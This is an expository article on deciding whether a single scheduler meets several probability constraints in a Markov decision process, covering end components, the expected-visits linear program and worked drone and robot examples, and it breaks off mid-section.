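# Deciding whether one scheduler can meet several probability constraints in a Markov decision process, and the role of end components

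## Markov decision processes, schedulers and end components

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that involves both choice and chance. It has finitely many states, each with a set of available actions, and each action leads to a next state with known probabilities. Operations researchers use MDPs for planning under uncertainty. Computer scientists use them to model network protocols, controllers and randomised programs, and to prove that these behave acceptably. They do this by probabilistic model checking, in which a program computes whether a model meets a requirement, such as reaching a goal with probability at least 0.9.

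Most systems have several requirements, which often conflict. Multi-objective model checking is the problem of deciding whether a single scheduler can meet all of them.

The field began with a narrower question, whether a randomised program meets its specification with probability one. Hart and Sharir, and separately Lehman and Shelah, used this as their definition of correctness in the early 1980s. When several processes run concurrently, something must also choose which one moves next, and the programmer usually can't predict the choice. Vardi in 1985, and Pnueli and Zuck in 1986, therefore required success with probability one under every possible "scheduler", meaning every way of making these choices. The term is now used even for models that have no processes to schedule. In 1995 Courcoubetis and Yannakakis showed in *The Complexity of Probabilistic Verification* that this test takes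 time quadratic in the size of the program and doubly exponential in the length of the specification, with a matching lower bound. The doubly exponential growth is less of a problem in practice because specifications tend to be short, while programs tend to be long.

*Multi-Objective Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Etessami, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2008) gave an algorithm that decides whether one scheduler can meet several probability bounds, in time polynomial in the size of the MDP. Operations research already had a long literature on MDPs with several objectives, mostly about discounted rewards or long-run averages, but as far as Etessami and colleagues could tell, none of it implied even their result for simple targets. Model checkers now handle such queries routinely. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*, a tutorial by Volk, Heck and colleagues (2026), treats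 them as one of several property types that the model checker Storm supports.

### A drone at a junction

A hypothetical delivery drone at a junction has three choices. It can fly directly through bad weather, which usually works but sometimes ends in a crash. It can take a detour, which is safe but drains the battery, so half the time the drone has to land and is stranded with its parcel. Or it can retreat to the depot, where it can wait or return to the junction.

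| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| junction | direct | delivered 0.9, crashed 0.1 |
| junction | detour | delivered 0.5, stranded 0.5 |
| junction | retreat | depot 1 |
| depot | return | junction 1 |
| depot | wait | depot 1 |
| delivered, crashed, stranded | stay | same state 1 |

The table gives the whole MDP except the initial state, which is the junction. An MDP consists of a finite set S of states, an initial state, a finite set Act of actions, and a function P that gives, for each state s and action a available there, a probability distribution over next states. P(s, a, t) is the probability of moving to t when a is taken in s. The states delivered, crashed and stranded are absorbing, which means the system never leaves them.

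Real models differ mainly in size. The running example of Volk and colleagues is a children's board game in which players try to pick all the fruit before a raven arrives. The die determines each move unless it shows the basket, in which case the players choose. A cut-down version has 90 states, and the full game has around 22,500.

### Schedulers and the probability of a run

A scheduler is a rule for choosing the next action. In general, it maps the entire history to a probability distribution over the available actions. A scheduler is memoryless if its choice depends only on the current state, and deterministic if it never randomises. These restrictions are independent, so a memoryless scheduler may randomise and a deterministic one may depend on the history.

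Volk and colleagues define schedulers as deterministic, while Etessami and colleagues let them randomise. This difference does not matter when the objective is to reach a single target or stay inside a single set of states. Chatterjee, de Alfaro and Henzinger (2012), in *Strategy Improvement for Concurrent Reachability and Safety Games*, recall that both players in a turn-based game with such an objective have deterministic, memoryless optimal strategies, and an MDP is such a game with one player.

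A scheduler may need memory to meet two requirements. Suppose the drone must visit the depot with probability 1 and also deliver with probability at least 0.9. No memoryless scheduler can do both, because it retreats from the junction with the same probability q on every visit. If q = 1, the drone never delivers. If q < 1, then with probability 1 − q the drone takes another action at its first decision and never reaches the depot. A scheduler that retreats on the first visit to the junction and flies direct on the second meets both requirements exactly, without randomizing.

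*Simple Strategies in Multi-Objective MDPs* (Delgrange, Katoen and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the same effect with a small MDP that has two target sets. One deterministic memoryless scheduler reaches each target with probability 0.7. A deterministic scheduler that acts differently on its first visit to a certain state raises these probabilities to 1 and 0.8. Randomising evenly at that first visit instead gives 0.5 and 0.9, which may or may not be preferable.

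There are still practical reasons to avoid randomness. Delgrange and colleagues mention debugging, which depends on reproducible behaviour, and medical uses, where randomised strategies are unpopular. However, deciding whether some deterministic memoryless scheduler meets the bounds is NP-complete even for two objectives, whereas the unrestricted problem can be solved in polynomial time for any fixed number of objectives. Trying every candidate is impractical because the MDPs in the team's experiments often had more than 10^10,000 deterministic memoryless schedulers.

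Fixing a scheduler resolves every choice, so the system becomes an ordinary random process. A run is an infinite sequence of states and actions that this process can produce. Courcoubetis and Yannakakis first define the probability of the set of all runs that share a given finite beginning as the product of the probabilities of the steps in that beginning. A standard theorem of measure theory then extends these values uniquely to sets such as "all runs that ever visit the goal".

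Suppose the drone tosses a fair coin at every visit to the junction, flies direct on heads and retreats on tails, and always returns from the depot at once. The probability that a run begins junction, depot, junction, delivered is 0.5 × 1 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.225. Delivery after exactly n trips to the depot has probability 0.5^(n+1) × 0.9, and summing over n = 0, 1, 2, … gives a total delivery probability of 0.9. The system also has a run that shuttles between junction and depot forever, but that run has probability 0.

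### Constraints, separately and together

A reachability constraint bounds the probability of ever visiting a given set of states. A safety constraint, which some authors call an invariant constraint, bounds the probability of never leaving a given set.

Each kind of bound converts into the other. Let B be a set of bad states. Every run either visits B at some point or never does, so under any one scheduler

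Pr(reach B) + Pr(avoid B) = 1.

Hence Pr(reach B) ≤ c exactly when Pr(avoid B) ≥ 1 − c. For example, requiring the drone to crash with probability at most 0.05 is the same as requiring it to avoid a crash with probability at least 0.95. Baier, Chau and Klüppelholz (2024) use this conversion in *Certificates and Witnesses for Multi-Objective Queries in Markov Decision Processes* to rewrite every query with lower bounds only. Reaching and avoiding still differ in timing. A run that reaches its goal does so after finitely many steps, but avoidance must continue for the whole infinite run. A drone that waits at the depot forever, for instance, avoids a crash with probability 1.

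Now suppose the drone must deliver with probability at least 0.8 and crash with probability at most 0.05. Flying direct meets the first constraint, since it delivers with probability 0.9, and taking the detour meets the second, since it never ends in a crash. A verifier who checked the constraints one at a time would therefore find that each can be met.

No scheduler meets them together, however much memory or randomness it uses. In any run the drone either flies direct, takes the detour, or never leaves the junction for good. Let p be the probability that it flies direct and q the probability that it takes the detour, so p + q ≤ 1. The crash probability is 0.1p, so the bound of 0.05 forces p ≤ 0.5. The delivery probability is 0.9p + 0.5q. Since q ≤ 1 − p, this is at most 0.5 + 0.4p, and therefore at most 0.7.

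Checking each constraint separately shows whether some scheduler meets it. The joint question is whether a single scheduler meets every constraint. The answer is no if any constraint fails its separate check, but it can also be no when they all pass, because different constraints may need different schedulers.

If the delivery bound drops from 0.8 to 0.7, the answer becomes yes, but only with p = q = 0.5, so the scheduler must randomize between the two routes. Memory can't replace randomization here, because nothing random happens before the drone leaves the junction for good. A deterministic scheduler that leaves for good therefore always leaves by the same route, and the drone either crashes too often or delivers too rarely.

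Baier and colleagues sort multi-objective queries by two features: whether they concern some scheduler or every scheduler, and whether they join the constraints by "and" or by "or". Two of the four combinations fall apart into separate checks. Some scheduler meets at least one constraint exactly when one of the constraints is achievable by itself, and every scheduler meets all constraints exactly when each constraint holds under every scheduler. The two remaining forms are the hard ones, and each is the negation of the other. For the drone they read:

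- Some scheduler has Pr(reach delivered) ≥ 0.8 and Pr(reach crashed) ≤ 0.05.
- Every scheduler has Pr(reach delivered) < 0.8 or Pr(reach crashed) > 0.05.

Saying that no scheduler meets both bounds means that every scheduler violates at least one of them. Violating a bound is the same as meeting the opposite bound, in which "at least" becomes a strict "less than". A method for deciding either whether some scheduler meets both bounds or whether every scheduler meets at least one can therefore decide the other question only if it handles strict bounds, as the method of Etessami and colleagues does.

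A "some scheduler" query is useful for designing a controller, because a scheduler that satisfies the query can serve as the controller. A verifier who has no control over the choices would use the "every scheduler" form instead. Etessami and colleagues applied this second form to large systems, which engineers verify one component at a time. Each component has a requirement of this kind: if its input satisfies one property with probability at least r₁ (the assumption), its output satisfies another with probability at least r₂ (the guarantee). The component meets this requirement exactly when every scheduler for the input either violates the assumption or satisfies the guarantee.

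### End components

The drone can shuttle between the junction and the depot indefinitely. Such loops cause most of the technical difficulties in the subject, and end components are used to handle them.

An end component is a set of states, together with at least one action for each state, that is "closed" and "recurrent", in the terms of Chatterjee and colleagues. Closed means that the chosen actions have no chance of leading outside the set. Recurrent means that the chosen actions can take the system from any state in the set to any other. A scheduler can therefore stay in an end component forever and keep visiting all of its states. It may also be able to leave, since some states may have other actions that lead out.

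The depot with the action "wait" is an end component. The junction and depot with the actions "retreat" and "return" form another, and adding "wait" gives a third. This third one is a maximal end component (MEC), meaning that no larger end component contains it. Each of the three absorbing states forms another MEC, so there are four in total. The actions "direct" and "detour" belong to no end component because they lead to states from which the process cannot return.

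Two different MECs never share a state. If they did, their union would still be closed, and the system could move between any two of its states through the shared one. The union would then be a larger end component, so neither MEC would be maximal. An MDP therefore has at most as many MECs as states, although it may have very many end components.

The central theorem is that under every scheduler, with probability 1, the states that a run visits infinitely often form an end component. It goes back to Courcoubetis and Yannakakis and to Luca de Alfaro's work of the late 1990s.

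There are only finitely many states and actions, so an infinite run must take some actions infinitely often. Suppose it takes action a in state s infinitely often, and a leads to state t with probability 0.1. The scheduler decides whether to take a, but it cannot influence which state follows. The chance of missing t a hundred times in a row is 0.9^100, about 0.00003, and the chance of missing it forever is 0. With probability 1 the run therefore visits t, and by the same argument it does so infinitely often. This means that the set of states and actions that occur infinitely often is closed. It is also recurrent, because every other action occurs only finitely often, so from some moment on the run uses only actions in the set. After that moment it still visits every state in the set infinitely often, so it follows a path within the set from each state to every other.

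This leaves four possible outcomes for the drone: delivered, crashed, stranded, or staying around junction and depot forever. Their probabilities add up to 1 under any scheduler. The standard treatment of loops represents staying forever as an outcome like the other three by merging each MEC into a single state with an extra action for staying.

Without such treatment, methods that compare actions one step at a time can go wrong. The best achievable probability of delivery is 0.9 at both the junction and the depot, since the drone can always return from the depot to the junction. If actions are compared by the value of the next state, retreating is therefore as good as flying direct. But a scheduler that always breaks this tie by retreating delivers with probability 0. Chatterjee and colleagues give an example of the same problem, in which the best probability of reaching the target is 1/2.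 A scheduler that always takes the looping action reaches the target with probability 0, but giving the other action any positive probability raises this to 1/2.

### Linear programs

A linear program is the problem of finding numbers that maximize or minimize a given weighted sum while satisfying a finite list of linear equations and inequalities. Known algorithms solve it in polynomial time, meaning that their running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the list.

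The best probability of reaching a single target fits this form, and Chatterjee and colleagues state the program. It has one variable x(s) for each state s, with a value between 0 and 1. The variable equals 1 at the target, and at every state it must be at least the average of x over the next states, for each available action. The solution is the choice of values with the smallest sum. With delivery as the target, the drone's junction contributes three inequalities:

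- x(junction) ≥ 0.9 + 0.1 · x(crashed)
- x(junction) ≥ 0.5 + 0.5 · x(stranded)
- x(junction) ≥ x(depot)

The constraint for the depot is x(depot) ≥ x(junction). The smallest feasible values are 0 for crashed and stranded and 0.9 for junction and depot. The loop between junction and depot forces their values to be equal but allows any common value from 0.9 to 1, and minimising the sum selects 0.9.

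Such a program can only be used to check one constraint at a time. Its variables give the best probabilities that any scheduler can achieve for a single target, and a different scheduler may be best for a second target, as in the drone example. Deciding a joint query requires variables that describe the behaviour of one scheduler, from which the probabilities for all the targets can be computed.

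## Three actions and two targets: the linear program of expected visits

Etessami and colleagues use variables of this kind. Their opening example is small enough to solve by hand. It has two absorbing targets, P1 and P2, and one state, s, where the scheduler chooses among three actions.

| Action in s | Reaches P1 | Reaches P2 | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| a2 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
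| a3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

Action a1 is best for P1 and a2 is best for P2, while a3 gives the highest total probability of reaching a target. The scheduler decides only once, so memory does not help. A deterministic scheduler can produce only the vectors (0.6, 0), (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5). A scheduler that picks the actions with probabilities p1, p2 and p3 reaches P1 with probability 0.6·p1 + 0.5·p3 and P2 with probability 0.8·p2 + 0.5·p3. As p1, p2 and p3 vary, these vectors fill the triangle whose corners are the three deterministic vectors.

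The achievable set also contains every vector below and to the left of a point in the triangle, since a scheduler that reaches P1 with probability 0.5 also meets the weaker bound of 0.3. With P1 on the horizontal axis and P2 on the vertical axis, the set is a four-sided region with corners (0, 0), (0.6, 0), (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). Its upper right edge is the Pareto curve, the achievable vectors in which no entry can rise without another falling. The curve consists of two straight segments that meet at (0.5, 0.5). Between (0, 0.8) and (0.5, 0.5), the scheduler mixes a2 with a3, and each percentage point gained on P1 lowers P2 by 0.6 points. Between (0.5, 0.5) and (0.6, 0), it mixes a3 with a1, and each point gained on P1 lowers P2 by 5 points. Mixing a1 with a2 gives points below the curve. For example, an even mix gives (0.3, 0.4), whereas a2 and a3 in proportions 0.4 and 0.6 give (0.3,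 0.62).

Suppose a verifier asks for P1 with probability at least 0.55 and P2 with probability at least 0.25. The point (0.55, 0.25) is the midpoint of the steep segment, so it is only just achievable.

### The variables and constraints

The variables of the linear program are the entries of the expected-visits vector. For each non-target state s and action a, the entry y(s, a) is the expected number of times that the scheduler takes a in s, which can be larger than 1 if the system returns to s. The scheduler's own probabilities would work as variables for a single decision, but with two decisions in a row, the probability of reaching a target involves the product of two of these probabilities, and a linear program cannot contain products of variables.

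Let start(s) be 1 if s is the initial state and 0 otherwise. Let F₁, …, F_k be the target sets, which may overlap, and r₁, …, r_k their bounds. The program of Etessami and colleagues also has a variable y(g) for each target state g. In the sums below, t runs over the non-target states and b over the actions available in t.

- Balance, for each non-target state s: Σ_a y(s, a) − Σ_{t,b} P(t, b, s) · y(t, b) = start(s)
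- Arrival, for each target state g: y(g) = Σ_{t,b} P(t, b, g) · y(t, b)
- Bound, for each target set F_i: Σ_{g in F_i} y(g) ≥ r_i
- Sign: every variable is at least 0.

The scheduler takes exactly one action each time the system is in s, so the sum of y(s, a) over all actions a is the expected number of visits to s. Each visit is either the start of the run or an arrival from some state t. If the scheduler takes action b in t an expected y(t, b) times, this produces P(t, b, s) · y(t, b) expected arrivals in s. The balance equation therefore requires the expected visits to s, minus the total expected arrivals, to equal start(s).

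In the arrival equation, y(g) is likewise the expected number of times a run enters the target state g from outside. Because targets are absorbing, a run does this either once or never, so y(g) is the probability of reaching g. A run also enters at most one target state, so the sum of y(g) over the states in F_i is the probability of reaching F_i, which the bound compares with r_i.

Etessami and colleagues note that this program can be derived from the dual of the single-target program. The dual of a linear program is a companion program with one variable for each inequality of the original, and the single-target program has one inequality for each state and action.

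In the three-action example, the process never returns to s, so the program reduces to four lines. The variables y1, y2 and y3 stand for y(s, a1), y(s, a2) and y(s, a3).

- y1 + y2 + y3 = 1
- 0.6·y1 + 0.5·y3 ≥ 0.55
- 0.8·y2 + 0.5·y3 ≥ 0.25
- y1, y2, y3 ≥ 0

Adding five times the second line to the third gives 3·y1 + 0.8·y2 + 3·y3 ≥ 3. Since the variables sum to 1, the left side equals 3 − 2.2·y2, so y2 must be 0. The second line then requires y1 ≥ 0.5, and the third requires y3 ≥ 0.5. The only solution is y1 = y3 = 0.5, so the scheduler must choose a1 and a3 with probability 0.5 each.

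### Reading a scheduler off a solution

In this example the variables are already probabilities. In general they are not, and the scheduler comes from normalising them at each state:

probability of a in s = y(s, a) / Σ_b y(s, b).

Suppose that a failed a1 led back to s. Each use of a1 would then add 0.4 expected arrivals in s, and the balance equation would become 0.6·y1 + y2 + y3 = 1. For the bounds (0.75, 0.25), the solution is y1 = 5/6, y2 = 0 and y3 = 1/2. The expected number of visits to s is y1 + y2 + y3 = 4/3. Dividing each value by 4/3 gives a memoryless scheduler that takes a1 with probability 5/8 and a3 with probability 3/8.

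A direct calculation confirms this. On each visit to s, the scheduler reaches P1 with probability 5/8 · 0.6 + 3/8 · 0.5 = 0.5625, reaches P2 with probability 0.1875, and returns to s with probability 0.25. Dividing the first two numbers by 0.75, the probability of not returning, gives 0.75 and 0.25.

### Dead ends and infinite visits

The original example has a trap that the four-line program avoided silently. With probability 0.4, action a1 leads to an absorbing state that is not a target. Call this state "lost", and suppose that a2 leads there too when it fails. If the program kept this state, with its single action "stay", the balance equation would read

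y(lost, stay) − (0.4·y1 + 0.2·y2 + y(lost, stay)) = 0.

The terms for staying cancel, which leaves 0.4·y1 + 0.2·y2 = 0. The program would then forbid both a1 and a2 and wrongly reject (0.55, 0.25). This happens because a run that enters "lost" stays there forever. If a scheduler enters "lost" with positive probability, the expected number of visits is infinite, and no finite value of y(lost, stay) can represent that.

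Etessami and colleagues therefore first search the MDP's graph for a path from each non-target state to some target, and delete the states that have none. The probabilities of moving to deleted states then drop out of the equations, as the 0.4 and 0.2 did above. The search takes little computation because it depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are.

Even after clean-up removes the states where getting stuck is unavoidable, a scheduler can still choose to get stuck. For example, when the drone's target is delivery, clean-up keeps both junction and depot, and a scheduler that always retreats and returns visits them infinitely often.

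If a scheduler gets to a point from which it will never reach a target, the repair is to switch to a memoryless scheduler that reaches one with positive probability, which always exists after clean-up. The switch cannot lower any target's probability, because all of them were 0 from that point. If the original scheduler is memoryless, the repaired one is too, because the repair only changes choices in states from which the original never reached a target.

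The repair may raise a probability, which is harmless only if every bound is a lower bound. A drone that must crash with probability at most 0.05 might need to stay in a loop to avoid crashing. Baier and colleagues therefore give a version of the program for upper bounds only when the MDP has no end components apart from its target states.

For lower bounds, the linear program replaces the balance equation with an inequality that requires expected visits to s to be at most start(s) plus arrivals. Some flow may then disappear at any state, as if the scheduler had stopped there. This is safe because lost flow can only reduce the amount that reaches the targets. In the three-action example, even the state "lost" could be included, because its constraint would become −(0.4·y1 + 0.2·y2) ≤ 0, which always holds.

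### Why memory adds nothing when targets are absorbing

The central result of Etessami and colleagues on reachability, their Theorem 3.2, concerns a cleaned-up MDP with absorbing targets and positive lower bounds. It states that the following are equivalent:

- Some memoryless scheduler, possibly randomised, meets all the bounds.
- The linear program has a solution.
- Some scheduler, however much memory it uses, meets all the bounds.

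The proof starts with a memoryless scheduler that meets the bounds and shows that its expected visits solve the program. After the repair, this scheduler has a positive probability of reaching a target from every state. If there are n non-target states, it reaches a target from each of them within n steps with probability at least c, where c > 0 is the smallest of these n-step probabilities. The probability that the run is still outside the targets is then at most 1 − c after n steps, (1 − c)² after 2n steps, and so on. The expected number of steps before the run ends is therefore at most n + n(1 − c) + n(1 − c)² + … = n/c, so every y(s, a) is finite. The balance and arrival equations hold because they only count visits, and the bounds hold because the scheduler meets them.

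(The original proof puts this in terms of matrices. If M holds the one-step probabilities between non-target states under the scheduler, the powers of M shrink to zero, so I − M has the inverse I + M + M² + …, whose entries are the expected visits.)

Conversely, normalising any solution of the program gives a scheduler. Normalisation is impossible at states where all the variables are 0, but the scheduler never reaches them, because the balance equation forces positive flow out of the initial state and out of any non-target state that receives flow. The choice at these unreached states can be arbitrary.

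The scheduler's true expected visits need not match the solution everywhere. Suppose the drone's target is delivery, and set y(junction, direct) = 1 and y(depot, wait) = 100, with every other action at 0. All the balance equations hold, because each wait at the depot counts once as a departure and once as an arrival. The solution therefore includes 100 expected waits at the depot, which the drone never visits.

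Such phantom loops do not affect the targets. The states that pass flow on to a target, either directly or through other states, form a group that receives no flow from outside, because any state that sends flow into the group also passes flow on to a target and so belongs to it. The group's balance equations therefore form a self-contained system, which the scheduler's true expected visits also satisfy. The difference between any two solutions stays the same when multiplied by the group's transition matrix. The powers of that matrix shrink to zero, because the scheduler eventually leaves the group with probability 1, so the difference is zero and the system has only one solution. This means that the variables within the group are the true expected visits. All flow into the targets comes from the group, so y(g) is exactly the probability that the scheduler reaches g, and the scheduler meets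 every bound.

It remains to show that a scheduler with memory cannot achieve more than a memoryless one. Let U be the set of vectors that arbitrary schedulers achieve and U₀ the set that memoryless schedulers achieve. The first two parts of the proof describe U₀ by linear constraints, so U₀ is convex: it contains the whole line segment between any two of its points. Suppose some vector r were in U but not in U₀. A standard theorem says that a flat boundary (a "separating hyperplane") then has r on one side and all of U₀ on the other. In terms of numbers, there are weights w₁, …, w_k such that

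w₁r₁ + … + w_k r_k > w₁x₁ + … + w_k x_k for every x in U₀.

The weights can't be negative, because U₀ contains every vector that is smaller than one of its members. If w₁ were negative, lowering x₁ without limit would make the right side as large as one likes. (For this step one allows negative bounds, which any scheduler meets.)

The weights can be treated as rewards. When a run enters a target state, the scheduler receives w_i for every target set F_i that contains the state, so its expected reward is w₁·Pr(reach F₁) + … + w_k·Pr(reach F_k). The scheduler that achieves r has an expected reward of at least the left side of the inequality. Maximising a single expected reward of this kind is a classical problem that always has a memoryless, deterministic optimal scheduler. The expected reward of that optimal scheduler is at least as high as that of the scheduler for r, and its vector of probabilities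 is in U₀. This contradicts the inequality, so U and U₀ are equal.

In the three-action example, suitable weights for the steep segment are 5 for P1 and 1 for P2. Actions a1 and a3 then both earn 3, while a2 earns 0.8. No scheduler can earn more than 3, and every mixture of a1 and a3 earns exactly 3. This tie explains how a deterministic scheduler can be optimal for any fixed weights even though the bounds (0.55, 0.25) require randomisation. Any vector beyond this segment is unachievable because its weighted sum would exceed 3.

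The argument depends on the targets being absorbing. If the drone must visit the depot and then deliver, it should earn the depot's reward only on its first visit, so the reward depends on the history. The classical theorem does not cover such rewards, and the drone example showed that the scheduler may need memory. The usual remedy is to store the targets already visited in the state, but the number of states can then grow exponentially with the number of targets.

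### Why discounted rewards are easier

An alternative to using the hyperplane is to take the scheduler with memory, compute its expected visits and normalise them. *Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Objectives* (Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger, 2006) does this for discounted rewards, where a reward at step t is multiplied by β^t for some fixed β below 1. It weights visits in the same way, so the total over all states and actions is 1 + β + β² + … = 1/(1 − β) for every scheduler. With β = 0.9 the total is 10, even for a drone that waits at the depot for ever.

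Since these "discounted frequencies" are always finite, normalising any scheduler's frequencies directly gives a memoryless scheduler with the same frequencies at every state and action, and therefore the same expected discounted reward for every objective. The linear program for discounted reward is nearly the same as the one for reachability, except that it multiplies arrivals by β and needs no clean-up.

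Without discounting, a scheduler with memory can have infinite expected visits even after the repair. Suppose the drone flies direct on its nth visit to the junction with probability 1/(n+1)², and otherwise retreats and returns. After every finite history it still has a positive chance of delivering. But the probability that it never flies direct, and so shuttles for ever, is (1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9)(1 − 1/16)… = 1/2. Its expected number of visits to the junction is therefore infinite and cannot be normalised. A memoryless scheduler cannot behave like this because its probability of leaving is the same on every visit.

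Discounting a reachability query would change its meaning. With β = 0.9, a delivery at step 20 would count as about 0.12 of a delivery. In *Quantitative Multi-Objective Verification for Probabilistic Systems*, Forejt, Kwiatkowska and colleagues similarly object that discounting does not accurately capture properties such as the expected total time until an algorithm finishes.

In both settings the problem is much harder for deterministic schedulers. Chatterjee, Majumdar and Henzinger show why with the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a given list of numbers add up to a given total. Suppose the numbers are 3, 5 and 8 and the total is 7. The corresponding chain has three states, one per number, with two actions in each. Action L adds the state's number to a first reward, and R adds it to a second. (This ignores discounting, which can be handled by rescaling the rewards.) The scheduler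 must earn at least 7 of the first reward and at least 9 of the second. Since the numbers sum to 16, it must earn exactly 7 and 9. A randomised scheduler can do this in expectation by choosing L with probability 7/16 in every state. A deterministic scheduler would need a subset that adds up to 7, and there is none. A fast method for deterministic schedulers would therefore also solve subset sum fast, and subset sum is NP-complete. The linear program is fast because it may split a state's expected visits between two actions.

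### Strict bounds

The program has one variable for each state-action pair and one for each target state, so its size is proportional to that of the MDP and solving it takes polynomial time. Forejt, Kwiatkowska and Parker observe that most probabilistic model checkers instead use value iteration, which handles much larger systems.

Linear programs allow "at least" but not "more than", so strict bounds need a small trick. Etessami and colleagues add one variable z ≥ 0. They write each strict bound Pr(reach F_j) > r_j as

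Σ_{g in F_j} y(g) ≥ r_j + z

and then maximise z. If the largest possible z is positive, the solution beats every strict bound, and normalising it gives a memoryless scheduler that does so. If the program has no solution, or if the largest z is 0, no scheduler will do. One variable is enough for any number of strict bounds, because a scheduler that beats all of them beats each by at least its smallest margin.

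For example, can some scheduler reach P1 with probability at least 0.55 and P2 with probability more than 0.25? With weights 5 and 1, the weighted sum of the two probabilities is at most 3 under every scheduler, but these bounds require at least 5 · 0.55 + 0.25 + z = 3 + z. So z can only be 0, and the answer is no. If the bound on P1 drops to 0.5, a3 allows z = 0.25 and the answer becomes yes.

### Comparing probabilities and adding up rewards

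Because the program represents each probability as a sum of variables, a constraint can also compare two probabilities. In the three-action example, a scheduler reaches P1 and P2 with equal probability exactly when 0.6·y1 = 0.8·y2. Action a3 achieves this by itself, and so does mixing a1 and a2 in the ratio 4 to 3.

Gerlach, Winkler and colleagues (2026), in *Tractable Hyperproperties for MDPs*, study such comparisons in general. One of their examples is John von Neumann's method for getting a fair result from a biased coin, which tosses the coin twice, returns the first result if the two differ, and otherwise starts again. The result is fair if the bias never changes. Gerlach and colleagues let a scheduler choose the bias separately for each toss, with the probability of a 0 anywhere between 0.59 and 0.61, and ask whether the outcomes 01 and 10 are equally likely under every scheduler. Their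 program gives a reward of 1 for 01 and −1 for 10, and computes the smallest and largest expected reward. These values show that the two probabilities are not always equal, but never differ by more than 0.1.

The true gap is even smaller. The scheduler that most favours 01 uses 0.61 for the first toss and 0.59 for the second, so in each round 01 has probability 0.61 · 0.41 = 0.2501 and 10 has probability 0.39 · 0.59 = 0.2301. If the round ends the game, the conditional probabilities are about 0.521 and 0.479, a gap of 0.042.

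This check takes polynomial time because both outcomes are absorbing. But the problem is NP-complete if a query joins several conditions and some of them require two probabilities to differ by at least ε, even when every condition concerns the same absorbing target set. Such a condition holds if either the first probability is larger by at least ε or the second is, and a linear program cannot express this "or".

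Expected visits also give expected totals: if each use of an action takes a fixed amount of time or energy, the expected total is the sum of y(s, a) times that amount. In an example by Forejt and colleagues, a machine must finish two jobs. It can run a job fast, which takes 1 unit of time and 20 of energy but fails with probability 0.1, or slowly, which takes 3 units of time and 10 of energy and never fails. If the machine must finish with probability 1 and use at most 20 units of energy on average, the shortest expected time is 6. Two slow jobs use exactly 20 units of energy, so running either job fast would exceed the limit.

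Infinite visits cause a problem again with total rewards, and this time no repair can fix it. Forejt and colleagues describe a system with a single choice between two loops, one of which gives a reward of 1 at every step. A scheduler that enters the rewarding loop with probability one in a billion has an infinite expected reward, so it meets any lower bound on the reward even though it almost never enters that loop. Such an answer could hide a mistake in the model, so they exclude queries in which a reward to be maximised or bounded from below can have an infinite expected total under schedulers that meet the probability bounds.

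## Reaching a goal safely in a system with a loop: the end-component quotient

Loops also complicate queries that combine reaching a goal with avoiding a danger. Suppose a robot can move freely between two rooms, p and q, and starts in p. From p, it can take a short route to the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.9 and ends in a crash with probability 0.1. From q, it can take a long route to the goal, which succeeds with probability 0.7 and otherwise leaves the robot stuck but undamaged.

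| State | Action | Next state and probability |
|---|---|---|
| p | short | goal 0.9, crash 0.1 |
| p | move | q 1 |
| q | long | goal 0.7, stuck 0.3 |
| q | move | p 1 |

The states goal, crash and stuck are absorbing. The robot cannot wait in a room, so it can avoid both routes forever only by moving back and forth between the two rooms. These rooms with their "move" actions form an end component, and the only other end components are the three absorbing states.

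Consider two queries:

- The ambitious query: can the robot reach the goal with probability at least 0.75 and avoid a crash with probability at least 0.96?
- The cautious query: can it reach the goal with probability at least 0.35, avoid a crash with probability at least 0.96, and avoid getting stuck with probability 1?

### What the loop breaks

Take the goal alone first. The best probabilities of reaching it satisfy the optimality equations

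x(p) = max(0.9, x(q)) and x(q) = max(0.7, x(p)).

The true value is 0.9 in both rooms but, as with the drone's junction and depot, any common value from 0.9 to 1 also solves the equations. Above 0.9, each room's value is justified only by the other's. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2024) recall in *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* that the true values are always the smallest solution, which is why minimising the sum worked for the drone.

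An algorithm that updates its estimates step by step may never find the smallest solution if it starts too high. Starting from 0 in both rooms, the first round of updates gives 0.9 and 0.7, and the second gives 0.9 and 0.9. Starting from 1, every round gives 1 and 1. A program that computes lower and upper bounds on the answer therefore can't narrow the interval beyond 0.9 to 1. *Approximating Values of Generalized-Reachability Stochastic Games* (2019) describes the same failure in a loop of three states with one exit each, where the estimate stays at 1 although the true value is that of the best exit.

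A value of 0.8 for both rooms would not cause this problem, because the short route would look better than moving, and the equation for p would raise the value to 0.9. *Stopping Criteria for Value Iteration on Stochastic Games with Quantitative Objectives* (2023) gives the precise condition for two-player games: a false solution needs an end component whose inner actions look at least as good as its exits. Brázdil and colleagues likewise call end components the only cause of upper estimates failing to converge.

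For safety, the true value is the largest solution instead. Let x be the best probability of staying in the two rooms forever. Taking either route makes this impossible, so the equations are x(p) = max(0, x(q)) and x(q) = max(0, x(p)). Any common value from 0 to 1 solves them, but the true value is 1, because the robot can always keep moving between the rooms. Picking the smallest solution would give 0. A query that mixes reachability with safety therefore needs a better method than a rule for choosing among solutions.

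The linear program of expected visits has a related problem. Its balance equations for the two rooms are

- y(p, short) + y(p, move) = 1 + y(q, move)
- y(q, long) + y(q, move) = y(p, move)

Adding the same amount to both "move" variables turns any solution into another one, so the expected visits have no upper limit. Adding the two equations cancels the moves and leaves

y(p, short) + y(q, long) = 1.

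Every solution therefore describes a robot that eventually takes one of the routes with probability 1. If a scheduler keeps the robot in the rooms forever with probability 0.6, the expected number of visits is infinite, so no solution of the program represents that scheduler.

Replacing the balance equations with inequalities, as one can for lower bounds, lets flow disappear in any state. For example, suppose a corridor has a single action, which leads to a crash with probability 0.5 and to the goal otherwise. With inequalities, 80% of the flow could disappear in the corridor, and the program would then accept an upper bound of 0.1 on the crash probability. No scheduler achieves this, since the robot cannot stop in the corridor. Flow should disappear only in end components, because only there can a run stay forever.

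### Why one state can replace a whole end component

The scheduler's starting state within an end component makes no difference, because the scheduler can reach any exit from there with probability 1. The robot needs at most one move to do so. In general, suppose the desired exit action is available in state u. Every state in the component has a path to u that uses only the component's actions. The scheduler reaches u with probability 1 by always picking an action that begins a shortest such path.

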